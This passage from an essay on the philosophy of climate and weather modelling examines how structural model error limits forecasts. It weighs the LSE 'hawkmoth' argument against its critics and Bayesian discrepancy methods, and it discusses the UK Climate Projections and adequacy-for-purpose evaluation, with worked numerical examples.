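This is less convincing, because a pond's population always lies between empty and full, so the equations' behaviour outside that range doesn't matter. The two laws are also close by the stricter standard of structural stability theory, which compares slopes as well as values. Their slopes differ by at most 0.08, while the slope of the Freshman's curve runs from 4 to −4. The critics also point out that the LSE group's 2013 paper printed the true law with two signs reversed, which raised the largest one-week difference from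 0.005 to 0.04. A measure of the difference between two equations should change when one of them changes, so this is not evidence that the measure is unreliable, as the critics claim.

There is also a general reason to expect divergence in a chaotic system, and it does not depend on the particular law that Frigg and colleagues chose. Suppose an equation is wrong by an amount e each week. Each of these errors doubles weekly, as a miscount would, but the later ones have less time to grow. If they all push the same way, the total after n weeks is

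e × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = e × (2ⁿ − 1)

which is almost exactly what a single miscount of size e at the start would have produced. An owner who counts fish to within 0.0001 but uses an equation that is wrong by 0.005 can forecast about seven weeks ahead instead of twelve. If he can count only to within 0.05, the faulty equation makes little difference.

Nabergall and colleagues call it "structural chaos" when model error destroys a forecast's skill faster than ordinary chaos would. By this rough estimate, that happens whenever the error in the equations is larger than the error in the starting state. Nabergall and colleagues are right that no theorem shows how common this is. But the pond is less unusual than they claim, because almost any error of similar size would have ruined the forecast for a particular week about as fast. The relative size of these two errors is what matters for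 a real model.

### What happens in working models

According to Nabergall and colleagues, most small variations in the structure of a climate or weather model do not greatly change its long-run averages, its large-scale patterns or its forecasts from a known starting state. This is their main empirical evidence that the pond is unusual.

It supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. Their example of a small variation is tuning parameters, but tuning cannot, by definition, remove a structural error. Modellers also try only the variations that occur to them, usually starting from a model that already works. If every version leaves out the same process, the forecasts can all agree and still be wrong.

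The critics themselves list cases where changing a model's structure had large effects. Engineers who leave the viscosity of air out of their equations cannot explain how wings set up the circulation that lifts the aircraft, although viscosity hardly matters in most of the surrounding air. Adding the chemistry on the surface of polar clouds to a model of the upper atmosphere produces an ozone hole, which no change in the starting state would have produced. Some models predict that global warming will cause a massive collapse of the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north, while others that treat ocean mixing similarly do not.

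Their most telling case is Hurricane Sandy, which struck the New York area in October 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, the ensemble run by ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, predicted the landfall very accurately, while the one run by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction predicted that the storm would go out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues write that, for a city deciding whether to prepare, the small structural differences between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting state. They even say that meteorologists generally regard structural error as the dominant source of error growth in weather forecasts.

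The Sandy forecasts are weaker evidence than they look, because each centre prepared its own starting states as well as using its own equations. To isolate the effect of the equations, someone would have to run each model from the other's starting states. Still, the critics' own example resembles the pond, since two respectable models, both run as ensembles, gave opposite advice about a single event. The critics do not deny that structural errors can do this, but they say no one has shown that such errors usually do.

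### From a pond to the climate

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, think the LSE group is probably targeting at least some climate modelling projects. A companion paper, *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (Goodwin and Winsberg, 2016), describes the case against those projects as an argument by analogy. The pond model is nonlinear and slightly wrong, and it gives bad probabilities. Climate models are also nonlinear and wrong, so, the argument goes, their probabilities are suspect. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the two cases are, and Goodwin and Winsberg maintain that many predictive models differ from the pond model in ways that matter.

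The Freshman's forecast was wrong about a particular week, whereas a climate projection usually concerns averages over decades, by which time the starting state largely no longer matters. The pond's two laws gave similar distributions over the long run.

The philosopher Corey Dethier goes further in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (2021), arguing that behaviour resembling chaos is neither necessary nor sufficient for small errors in a model's dynamics to produce wrong results. Trust in a climate model, on his view, should therefore not depend on the dispute about the analogy.

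A textbook estimate of global warming supports him, although it involves no chaos. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre. If the planet sheds 1.2 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms, it ends up 3.7/1.2, or about 3.1°C, warmer. Suppose the model omits a change in the clouds that begins only as the planet heats up and cuts the 1.2 to 0.9. The true warming is then about 4.1°C, so the missing term causes an error of about 1°C. Nabergall and colleagues allow for this when they ask what would happen if some missing process took effect only at higher temperatures.

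Lam defends the use of structural stability in climate science against the objection that it concerns patterns while forecasters need numbers. He points out that mathematicians can define chaos in terms of patterns too, so this alone cannot make structural stability different in kind from chaos. More importantly, a decision can depend on a difference of pattern. If the real ocean circulation can settle into two states and the model's version has only one, planners have a reason to distrust the model's forecasts of that circulation before anyone has calculated a distance between the real circulation and the model's version.

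That is a good reason to study such patterns, but it does not show that a typical structural error creates or removes one. Lam grants that the answer depends on which models one compares, what counts as a small change and how far ahead one looks, and that these questions remain open. An unstable model might also still be useful. He cites a 2010 paper by Andrew Majda and colleagues, whose title claims high skill in estimating the climate's slow response "despite structural instability".

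### Who has to prove what

In 2014 Frigg and colleagues wrote that people who predict with nonlinear models "have to argue that the model they use is one that is structurally stable". Lam thinks this demand is hopeless if taken literally, because it might disqualify most climate models. The clock example shows that meeting it would not be enough either. Lam proposes a weaker demand, that modellers make sure a particular prediction is stable enough for its purpose. In 1983 the mathematicians John Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes had similarly suggested that only the properties of a system that survive small changes to it are physically relevant.

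Nabergall and colleagues reject any general shift in the burden of proof and want to examine the evidence for each model and each decision separately. They think that philosophers who write about sciences with serious policy consequences should follow the rule "do no harm" and raise sweeping doubts only with the greatest care. They hold that the mere possibility of a tiny error in the equations is no reason to distrust a forecast. They accept that today's best climate models are unsuitable for some of the projections that policy depends on, especially regional ones, but attribute this to known faults such as coarse maps of the terrain and poorly understood processes.

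In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) of the LSE group answer at least four publications by Winsberg and his co-authors and say that the criticisms fail. They summarise their position by saying that if a model's dynamics is structurally unstable, structural error places limits in principle on its ability to give decision-relevant probabilities. This is easier to defend than the central claim of the 2014 paper, which covered any nonlinear model with even the slightest error. But structural instability is extremely hard to check for in a climate model, and a limit in principle may lie well beyond the date that a user cares about, as it does for someone predicting ten swings of a pendulum.

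The critics have the stronger mathematical argument. The theorems do not show that small structural errors usually ruin forecasts, so they cannot by themselves oblige every modeller to prove the opposite. But modellers have a more limited obligation that does not depend on the theorems. A modeller who tells a city to plan for a 10% chance of a flood is asking it to spend money based on that number, so she should be able to explain why equally defensible equations would not have given 1% or 40%.

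*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* doesn't rule this out, and Lam's proposal comes close to it. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody has the evidence. Trusting a model until something goes wrong is reasonable for next week's weather, because a bad model's errors will soon show. A forecast of the hottest day in London in 2080 can't be checked until then, so the lack of failures so far is no reason for confidence, and the LSE group's caution is justified regardless of what the theorems prove.

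### An experiment on real models

Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the pond experiment with two working weather models. A detailed model would take the place of the true law, and a model with different equations that needs less computing power would take the place of the Freshman's. For each of several hundred dates, the researchers would start an ensemble of each model from the same set of states and compare the probabilities that the two ensembles gave to an event somebody has to plan for, such as more than 50 mm of rain in a certain city seven days later.

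Researchers should report how often the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of a user's threshold, as 2% and 15% would for a reservoir manager who should act at 10%. If this happened on only a few dates in a hundred, the critics would be right about that model, event and user. If it happened on a third of the dates, the pond example would fairly represent that case.

The test is fair only if the two models differ from each other about as much as the better one differs from the atmosphere. Researchers can estimate how much the better model differs from the atmosphere by comparing its forecasts for the next few hours with observations, before chaos has had much time to act, though errors in the observations make the estimate less precise. If the two models are much more alike than that, their agreement means little. Nabergall and colleagues ask anyone who wants to study the question seriously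 to make this kind of decision: which equations are candidates for the system, what makes two of them close, and which simple models are fair stand-ins.

For climate projections, the same design would compare averages over decades. Lam suggests starting with how much of the uncertainty at each forecast range comes from the models and how much from natural variability. He cites a 2009 study by Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton, which found that differences between models tend to outweigh natural variability at longer ranges for ten-year average surface temperatures. This suggests that the choice of equations matters most for distant forecasts, which nobody can check in time.

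## The case for giving the model's error its own probability

Many Bayesian statisticians agree with the LSE group that nobody should take a wrong model's probabilities at face value, but they think forecasters can account for the model's error. They treat the size of the error as one more unknown, give it a probability distribution and add it to the forecast. The final probability of an outcome then depends only partly on the share of model runs that produce it.

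### Two equations

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed the version of this idea that a textbook chapter, *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, calls canonical. In its simplest form it consists of two equations:

world = model at its best setting + discrepancy

observation = world + measurement error

The best setting is the set of parameter values that brings the model closest to the world. The discrepancy is the gap that remains, a random quantity representing all the error that no choice of parameters can remove. In the fish pond example, it would include the heron's effect.

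Rougier (2007), in *Probabilistic Inference for Future Climate Using an Ensemble of Climate Model Evaluations*, applied the equations to climate change. He splits the gap between the climate and any single model run into a part that better parameter values would remove and a remainder, the discrepancy. Leaving out the discrepancy means claiming that the model would reproduce the climate exactly if somebody found the right setting. Rougier remarks that a scientist who believed this would stop improving the model and spend the rest of his career searching through its settings. He adds that setting the discrepancy to zero because it is hard to estimate makes climate scientists' work easier and policymakers' work harder.

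People who use the two equations usually assume that the discrepancy does not depend on which setting is best. Rougier gives two cases where this assumption could fail. The best setting might lie at the edge of the plausible range, where the model's simplifications start to break down, or one setting might be best for air pressure and another for the saltiness of the ocean. He and Michael Goldstein developed a more general framework that allows for such complications. He also concedes that there seem to be foundational difficulties in defining how any imperfect model relates to the world. The *Discussion* page of mogp-emulator's software documentation describes the discrepancy as a useful tool that has no true value and stands in for an extremely complex difference.

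### A number that comes from outside the model

Suppose a climate model forecasts 3°C of warming, and varying its parameters gives a bell curve around 3°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. A water company wants to know the chance of more than 4.5°C. That is three standard deviations above the forecast, so the chance is about 0.13%.

Now suppose the modellers judge that the discrepancy also follows a bell curve, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1°C, and that it is independent of the uncertainty about the parameters. The variances of independent quantities add, so

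total standard deviation = √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12

The 4.5°C mark is now only 1.34 standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance of passing it is about 9%, almost seventy times what it was. The result depends heavily on the size of the discrepancy:

| Standard deviation of the discrepancy | Chance of more than 4.5°C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% |
| 0.5°C | 1.7% |
| 1°C | 9% |
| 2°C | 23% |

If the company should protect itself whenever the chance is above 5%, its decision depends on whether the discrepancy's standard deviation is more or less than about 0.76°C. Someone has to judge how large that standard deviation is, because it can't be found by running the model.

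Rougier accepts that this turns a scientific forecast into an opinion, but he doesn't see that as a fault. He thinks it is a mistake to ask for "the" probability of 2°C of warming, because a probability summarises what some person knows, and a scientist can only give his own. That probability should still be disinterested, obey the rules of probability, and rest on judgements the scientist is prepared to defend. Rougier argues that nobody can avoid such judgements, because anyone who gives a probability for the future climate has assumed a distribution for it, whether or not they say so.

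### Choosing the distribution

Rougier shows how a scientist might choose a standard deviation for the model's error, using sea surface temperature near the Azores as an example. At its best setting, the model would probably come within 10°C of the truth but not within 1°C. The scientist might settle on a standard deviation of 2°C. For any single-peaked distribution, that gives at least a 95% chance that the error is below 6°C. A colleague might prefer 1.5°C. Rougier suggests first checking whether the difference changes the forecast that matters. If it does, they can compare each choice with past records. If the recorded temperatures repeatedly fall in the far tails of the distribution predicted by the model and its error together, the standard deviation is probably too small.

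They also have to decide how errors at different times and places go together. A model that has been too cool near the Azores for twenty years will probably go on being too cool, and a forecaster can correct for that:

corrected forecast = model's forecast + k × (past observation − model's value for the past)

Here k is the covariance of the past and future discrepancies, divided by the sum of the variances of the past discrepancy and the measurement error. Suppose the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 2°C in both periods, the correlation between the periods is 0.8, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Then k is 3.2/4.25, or about 0.75. If the model has been 1°C too cool, the forecaster should raise the forecast by about 0.75°C. Knowing the past error also reduces the standard deviation of the future discrepancy from 2°C to about 1.3°C. If the correlation were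 zero, the forecaster could learn nothing about the future error from the past one.

Experts sometimes know enough to set these values well. Rougier describes a study of an oil reservoir in which Peter Craig and colleagues had to specify how a model's errors in well pressure were related. They talked to the reservoir engineers, looked at a cruder version of the model, and concluded that errors tend to persist over time and are more alike within one well than between wells. Statisticians can then draw random examples of such errors and ask the engineers whether they look realistic.

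Past climate records can test the size of the past discrepancy. But Rougier admits that there is no direct way to validate the assumed size of the future discrepancy or its correlation with the past one. He can only recommend choosing values consistent with the records, and using records that include quantities similar to those in the forecast.

### Updating a wrong model

Bayesians have another reason to include the discrepancy, which is that their usual way of learning from evidence can fail badly without it. Imagine a forecaster who is sure that the daily chance of rain in some town is either 20% or 70%, and thinks both equally likely. In fact it is 50%. After 100 days, 50 of them wet, the odds in favour of 70% are

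(0.7 × 0.3)⁵⁰ / (0.2 × 0.8)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1

The forecaster is now almost certain of something false, because Bayesian updating compares the candidates only with each other. The one that fits less badly gets almost all the probability, and more data makes the forecaster even more certain of it.

The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this in 1966. Under fairly mild conditions, the probabilities concentrate on whichever candidates are closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy (this time with each term weighted by its true probability). If one candidate is closest, the forecaster ends up certain of it, however bad it is. In 2012 Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed that under a wrong model, the forecaster's 95% interval need not contain even the least bad value 95% of the time.

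### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) study the problem with an example small enough to check by hand. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, calls it the simple machine. Someone puts an amount of effort x into a machine and gets an amount of work y out. The model is

y = βx

where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction, and loses proportionally more as the effort increases:

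y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At very low effort the friction hardly matters, so the true efficiency is 0.65. An analyst who ignores the discrepancy would estimate β by drawing the best straight line through zero. O'Hagan reports what happens for different amounts of data, with the standard deviation of each estimate in brackets:

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
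|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value of 0.65 is 3 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and nearly 7 after 91. The estimate has hardly moved, but the analyst has become much more confident in it. With unlimited data he would be certain that the value was 0.565, and someone who tested the machine at higher efforts would be equally certain that it was 0.529.

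In O'Hagan's second example, an object warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does, and the error in predicting its peak temperature depends heavily on when the readings are taken. The true peak is 12.17. An analyst who fits the wrong model to 91 readings taken well before the peak would predict a maximum of 19.42, with a standard deviation of 1.55. With the same number of readings spread across the peak, the prediction is 11.85, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Both predictions are four or more standard deviations from the truth, so the stated confidence is badly wrong. But the second error is only 0.3 of a degree, which many users could accept. A wrong model can still summarise the data well over the range it was fitted to, which in the second case includes the peak.

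### Why interpolation is easier to rescue

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then add a discrepancy to their model of the simple machine. They represent it with a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves, and centre it on zero because they assume they don't know the error's direction. The distribution for β becomes much wider and no longer narrows onto a wrong value as data accumulate, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the observations, are good and improve with more data. All the observations lie below an effort of 4, and more data does not improve predictions at 6. O'Hagan says predictions there are still acceptable but get worse further out.

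This is because the observations reveal only the sum of the model and the discrepancy. At an effort of 2, for instance, the machine actually produces about 1.18 units of work. With an efficiency of 0.65 the model predicts 1.30, so the discrepancy must be −0.12, and with an efficiency of 0.5 it predicts 1.00, so the discrepancy must be +0.18. The same calculation works at every point in the range, so for any value of β some discrepancy curve fits perfectly. Statisticians say that β is not identifiable. The ambiguity doesn't matter for predictions inside the range, which need only the sum.

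Far outside the range, the observations provide no information about the discrepancy, so the Gaussian process returns to its average of zero and the central prediction becomes βx. At an effort of 10, the two equally good fits predict 6.5 and 5.0, while the real machine produces 4.3.

The wrong model extrapolates less accurately with the machine's true efficiency than with the best-fitting value. At an effort of 6, the true value of 0.65 gives a prediction of 3.9 and the best-fitting value of 0.565 gives 3.4, while the machine produces 3.0. The best-fitting value is too low, but this partly compensates for the friction that the equation leaves out.

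*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) finds on theoretical grounds that the method is unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the physical system.

More data of the same kind cannot solve the extrapolation problem, but knowledge about the error can reduce it. The analyst knows that friction causes no loss when there is no effort and a greater loss as effort increases. O'Hagan therefore requires the discrepancy to start flat at zero and to slope downwards at two chosen points. He and Brynjarsdottir recovered the true efficiency only when they made realistic assumptions of this kind. To extrapolate, the analyst must also know how the error behaves where there are no measurements, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

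*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) draws the general lesson that modellers should quantify the error in a model's structure separately from the uncertainty in its inputs. This advice is sound when the missing process is well understood, as friction in a machine is. But climate modellers usually leave a process out because nobody knows how to represent it well, so they may have no equivalent of a friction law to draw on.

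### The UK Climate Projections of 2009

The most ambitious use of a discrepancy term for public policy was the UK Climate Projections of 2009 (UKCP09). The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, produced probabilities of changes in climate up to 2100 for squares 25 km across. *Climate Predictions with imperfect models* (Sexton, 2005), a planning talk, had already set out the basic idea that even the best set of inputs is imperfect and leaves a discrepancy from the real climate. *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (Frigg, Smith and Stainforth, 2015) describes how the finished system worked.

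The team asked experts which of the model's hundreds of parameters mattered most. The experts named 31, mostly concerning the atmosphere, and gave a plausible range for each. The team then ran a version of the model 280 times with different settings. This version had a simplified ocean that was 50 metres deep everywhere and had no currents. The team later added information from 17 runs of the full model.

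Those runs cover very few of the possible parameter settings. Trying just two values of each parameter in every combination would take 2³¹ runs, more than two billion. The team therefore built an emulator, a statistical formula fitted to the finished runs that estimates, with a margin of error, what the model would produce at any other setting. The team gave more weight to settings that matched past observations, after allowing for the discrepancy.

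To estimate the discrepancy, the team treated each of 12 climate models in turn as the real world. They searched for the setting at which their own model came closest to it and recorded the remaining difference. The average and spread of the 12 sets of differences gave the distribution of the discrepancy. *A methodology for probabilistic predictions of regional climate change* had presented this approach in 2007 as a way to allow for structural error. Finally, a regional model turned results on a grid of about 300 km into local ones. Under medium emissions, the central estimate for summer rainfall in central London was a fall of 20% to 30%.

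### What models with the same faults cannot reveal

Frigg, Smith and Stainforth published a short critique, *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* (2013), followed by the longer paper of 2015. They mainly object to using other models as a stand-in for the world. All climate models of the time ran on computers too slow to represent clouds realistically. The models also smoothed and lowered mountain ranges such as the Andes, and left out chains of small volcanic islands that visibly affect the winds.

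A little algebra shows why this matters. Let T be the truth, c the error that all the models share, and u the error peculiar to each one:

Met Office model = T + c + u₀

another model = T + c + u₁

difference = u₁ − u₀

The shared error c cancels when models are compared with each other, so no such comparison can detect it. Adding a hundred more models with the same fault would give a more precise estimate of how much the models differ from each other, but no information about c.

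Frigg and colleagues worry more that the resulting distribution is in the wrong place than that it is too narrow. If every model in the earlier example leaves out some process that would add 1°C of warming, the distribution should be centred on 4°C instead of 3°C. With the same spread, the chance of more than 4.5°C is about 33%, instead of the 9% the company would have planned for.

They compare the project to predicting the orbit of Mercury by combining several models based on Newton's laws. Those laws do not fully explain how Mercury's orbit slowly turns, so every Newtonian model misses part of the turn. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that a structural error can be small and predictable. The unexplained turn is about 43 seconds of arc per century, so it would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree, and most users of a Newtonian forecast would never notice it. Astronomers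 also measured the discrepancy long before Einstein explained it, by comparing the models with the planet, and they could have extended it forward quite successfully. UKCP09 faced a harder problem because nobody could observe the climate of the 2080s, and its models' past errors may not continue in the same way as conditions change.

Frigg and colleagues also doubt that the model was close enough to the real climate for a correction to work. They cite a 2004 study in which James Murphy and colleagues compared 53 versions of the model with observations of 32 climate variables. On average, the versions were 5 to 8 standard deviations from the observed values, and for some variables the gap was over 20. These gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the study measured them against variation in the observations without allowing for model error, which is what a discrepancy is supposed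 to cover. They do show that the discrepancy has to be large for some variables. Large errors in simulating today's climate can also alter the model's response to warming, because processes such as the melting of snow and sea ice depend on the actual temperature.

Another objection concerns the probabilities the team gave the model's parameters. The team treated values in the middle 75% of each expert's range as equally likely, with probabilities falling to zero at the ends. But one parameter is the speed at which ice falls out of clouds, and the modellers could as well have used the time it stays in them, which is inversely proportional to the speed. Treating all times as equally likely would give different probabilities from treating all speeds as equally likely, just as the Freshman's probabilities depended on whether he spread his belief over e or over its square root. The team tried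 two alternative distributions and found only modest effects on the projections, but Frigg and colleagues reply that neither was different enough to test the objection.

The other concerns chaos. The emulator assumed that each setting leads to one definite result, although runs of the same model from different starting states can differ for decades. Statisticians can relax that assumption by treating each run as a noisy measurement of an average, but they need repeated runs to estimate the noise. UKCP09 discussed only three runs that differed in their starting states. In all three, winter rainfall over England and Wales rose by about 20% over the century, with large differences from one decade to the next.

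### The defence, and the projections of 2018

The project's scientists knew about the shared faults. In the project's science report, *Climate change projections*, Murphy, Sexton and colleagues (2009) described their estimate of the discrepancy as a likely lower bound on the uncertainty from structural error. They had evidence that the models' errors were at least partly independent, and the average of many models had matched the present climate better than any single model. In a separate briefing report, which Frigg and colleagues quote, they argued that current models captured all the major processes known to matter over the next century. They considered the projections appropriate for decisions that people had to make "on the basis of current knowledge". An anonymous reviewer of the 2015 paper said the paper attacked a straw man, since the project had never claimed that its probabilities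 were good enough to use directly.

The reviewer's defence is hard to accept, because the project published worked examples that applied the probabilities to overheating buildings, forestry and flood management, and its stated purpose was to help planners with difficult choices. The scientists' defence is better, because a council that has to build a flood barrier this decade cannot wait for models without shared faults. Frigg and colleagues list seven conditions for trusting such projections, including that the models share no known shortcoming. They say that meeting any one of the seven would be a major research achievement, but they don't say what planners should use in the meantime.

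But calling the estimate a lower bound creates a problem on the Bayesians' own terms. In Rougier's view, a published probability should express what the scientist believes. Scientists who believe the uncertainty is larger than their distribution implies have not stated their probability. They should widen the distribution, even if they can only guess by how much.

A lower bound on the discrepancy's standard deviation can still settle some decisions. In the earlier example, if the standard deviation is at least 1°C and the distribution is centred correctly, the chance of more than 4.5°C is at least 9%. That is enough to decide for a user who should act above 5%, but not for one who should act above 20%. But if all the models are 1°C too warm, the chance with the same spread is only about 1%, and neither user should act. The lower bound therefore helps only people who have independent reason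 to believe that the models are not all wrong in the same direction. Basic physics or a record of past forecasts might provide that reason, but the differences between the models cannot.

The Met Office's 2018 projections kept the probabilities on a 25 km grid and updated them with a newer generation of models from other centres. They also included 28 separate global simulations, 15 from versions of the Met Office's own newer model and 13 from models built elsewhere. Planners can examine these one at a time as plausible futures, without attaching a probability to each. A water company can see, for instance, how its reservoirs would cope with a particular run of dry summers. That use does not require an estimate of the discrepancy, but the updated probabilities still do. They also still depend on comparisons between models, in which any shared error cancels out.

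## The case for judging each model by its purpose and record

The LSE group wants people who predict with nonlinear models to show that small errors in the equations do no harm. Bayesians offer a correction that statisticians could in principle add to any model. Other philosophers and modellers think that no general verdict on wrong models is possible, because a model can be good enough for one job and useless for another. They would decide whether to trust it for each job separately, mostly by looking at its past forecasts.

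### Adequate for what, and for whom

Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so testing whether the whole model is true makes little sense. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose, which means that people who use it in a specified way are very likely to achieve a specified goal.

A full specification of a model's purpose covers the target system, the goal, the user, the method and the circumstances. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes at the coast. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the water at certain places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours, and they run the model by a set procedure in a climate like today's. A verdict on the model applies only to that use. If one of its simplifications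 amplifies errors in the starting state, the model could fail with the forecasters' current measurements but succeed with better ones.

The UK projections of 2009 relied heavily on a model whose simplified ocean had no currents. Climate scientists have long used oceans like this to estimate how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which depends mainly on the atmosphere. But as Parker points out, such a model can't show how the ocean's circulation will change. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes a less obvious case, in which climate scientists gave some global models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

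A less realistic model is sometimes the better choice. Parker describes a 2014 study in which Haasnoot and colleagues compared water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They needed a model fast enough to try many policies within a five-year programme. They couldn't test its forecasts directly, since they ran it under several climate scenarios and at most one will happen. So they checked whether it put past lake levels on the right side of the thresholds where damage begins, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount.

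Parker calls this indirect testing, and the evidence it provides is stronger the more closely the test resembles the intended use. If a model correctly predicts how a pollutant spreads over simple terrain, that is only weak evidence that it can predict how a leak would spread from a nuclear reactor surrounded by complex terrain.

The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that evaluators will often be unable to say whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term change. He would ask only whether its results are real possibilities, meaning outcomes we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. That answers Katzav, but some planners need probabilities. Under the cost-loss rule, a water company needs to know how probable a ten-year drought is, so it can't decide whether to build a reservoir from a model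 that is adequate only for showing that such a drought could happen.

The account also assumes that the evaluator knows what the user wants. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that this kind of evaluation can fail when one group produces the data and another uses them. National weather and climate services face a similar difficulty, because they publish forecasts for thousands of users whose thresholds they don't know.

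### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, ask how a forecaster could find out whether a model is adequate. Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which researchers judge models against other models and treat the share of model runs that produce an outcome as its real probability. Nothing the models leave out can happen there. When something they leave out happens in the real world, Thompson and Smith call it a Big Surprise. They suggest the banking collapse of 2007–8 as an example, since the standard models many central banks used had no financial sector.

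In a weather-like task, such as predicting tomorrow's oil price, forecasters use the same system hundreds or thousands of times and soon see how each forecast turned out. In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, or the model may be obsolete before the outcome arrives. Thompson and Smith's examples are predicting how the euro would respond if Greece left it and whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which scientists did calculate.

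For weather-like tasks, forecasters can escape model-land by repeatedly testing the model on outcomes its builders had not seen. The results show how far ahead, in which seasons and for what kinds of weather its forecasts are useful. Thompson and Smith worked with a network of humanitarian charities that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release money. For a heatwave in Pakistan, they judged that forecasts made several days ahead were reliable enough for the charities to act on. They expect forecasts for some other hazards to contain almost no information. The charities should ignore those forecasts because, as Thompson and Smith write, it "is a nonsense" to use a misleading forecast on the grounds that it is the best available.

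Climate-like tasks require expert judgement about how the model relates to the world, and a plain statement of what the model can't do. For example, the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a range for global temperature in 2100 that contained the central 90% of climate models' results. The IPCC judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range.

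If the remaining chance divides equally between the two ends, this correction raises the probability of a temperature above the range from 5% to about 17%, which would change the decision of anyone who should act at 10%. For a bell curve, it multiplies the standard deviation by 1.7. Adding an independent discrepancy about 1.4 times as wide as the models' own spread would do the same, so the IPCC in effect chose a discrepancy term by judgement. These figures take "likely" to mean a two-thirds chance, which is the most cautious reading because the IPCC uses the word for any chance of at least 66%.

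### Whether to trust the experts

One objection is that this replaces a calculation with an opinion. Thompson and Smith say that the experts who made the IPCC's adjustment had worked on the models, so their judgement may have the same gaps as the models. Nobody will be able to correct that judgement before 2100.

Thompson and Smith reply, much as Rougier does, that nobody can avoid judgement. Taking the models' 90% range at face value means judging their structure to be perfect, and the modellers had already used judgement when they chose which processes to include.

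They are right that a judgement is unavoidable, but this doesn't show that two-thirds is a better figure than a half or 80%. Thompson and Smith refer to structured procedures for eliciting judgements, such as Roger Cooke's, in which analysts first score experts on questions whose answers the analysts already know. This scoring makes part of the problem weather-like. It can expose habitually overconfident experts and gives a reason to prefer some opinions to others. But an expert who does well on questions about recent rainfall may still be wrong about how clouds will behave in a much warmer world. Thompson and Smith accept that climate-like forecasts may never deserve as much confidence as weather-like ones.

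### What the archive shows about weather ensembles

Weather forecasters can measure the kind of correction that the IPCC had to estimate. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, checked ECMWF's ensemble against near-surface temperatures over all land in 2022. In a calibrated ensemble, the spread of the runs should match the typical error of their average. At short lead times the spread was 65% to 70% of what it should have been, and after five days it was about 88%.

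If the errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to contain the true temperature 90% of the time would contain it only about 70% to 75% of the time in short-range forecasts, and about 85% in five-day forecasts. So one of the world's leading ensembles needs a short-range correction nearly as large as the IPCC's. Temperature near the ground is hard for physics-based models to predict, and other variables may need less correction.

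Statisticians can also use ECMWF's archive to make the correction. Wessel and colleagues shifted and widened the ensemble's forecasts using a standard method based on past errors. For forecasts three days ahead, this improved the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by 14%. The CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible temperature threshold. Forecasters therefore do learn from experience where a model fails, as the LSE group's footnote describes, and this works well for ordinary weather.

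### Simple rules as competitors

A complex model can have small errors and still add nothing to what users already know. Evaluators therefore compare it with a simple baseline, such as temperatures on the same date in past years. Today's weather models beat that baseline for the coming days. A model run a year ahead still produces realistic-looking weather, but Thompson and Smith report that its detailed forecast for a given date contains less information than the baseline.

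A short research note from the LSE recommends this comparison as a way to decide when to take a complex model "off the table". It cites a 2015 paper in which Leonard Smith, Emma Suckling, Erica Thompson and Trevor Maynard scored retrospective forecasts of global temperature up to a decade ahead. Their baseline added the changes seen over similar intervals in the past to the latest observed temperature. Forecasts built on the Met Office's HadCM3 model beat this baseline, but in earlier work the baseline had beaten forecasts built on HadGEM2, a later Met Office model. Comparing the two models only with each other could not have shown that HadGEM2 did worse than a simple rule.

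In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Ten matched the observed warming within statistical uncertainty. Some of the others had assumed the wrong amounts of greenhouse gas, an error about the economy rather than the atmosphere. When the researchers compared warming per unit of extra trapped heat instead, 14 of the 17 matched.

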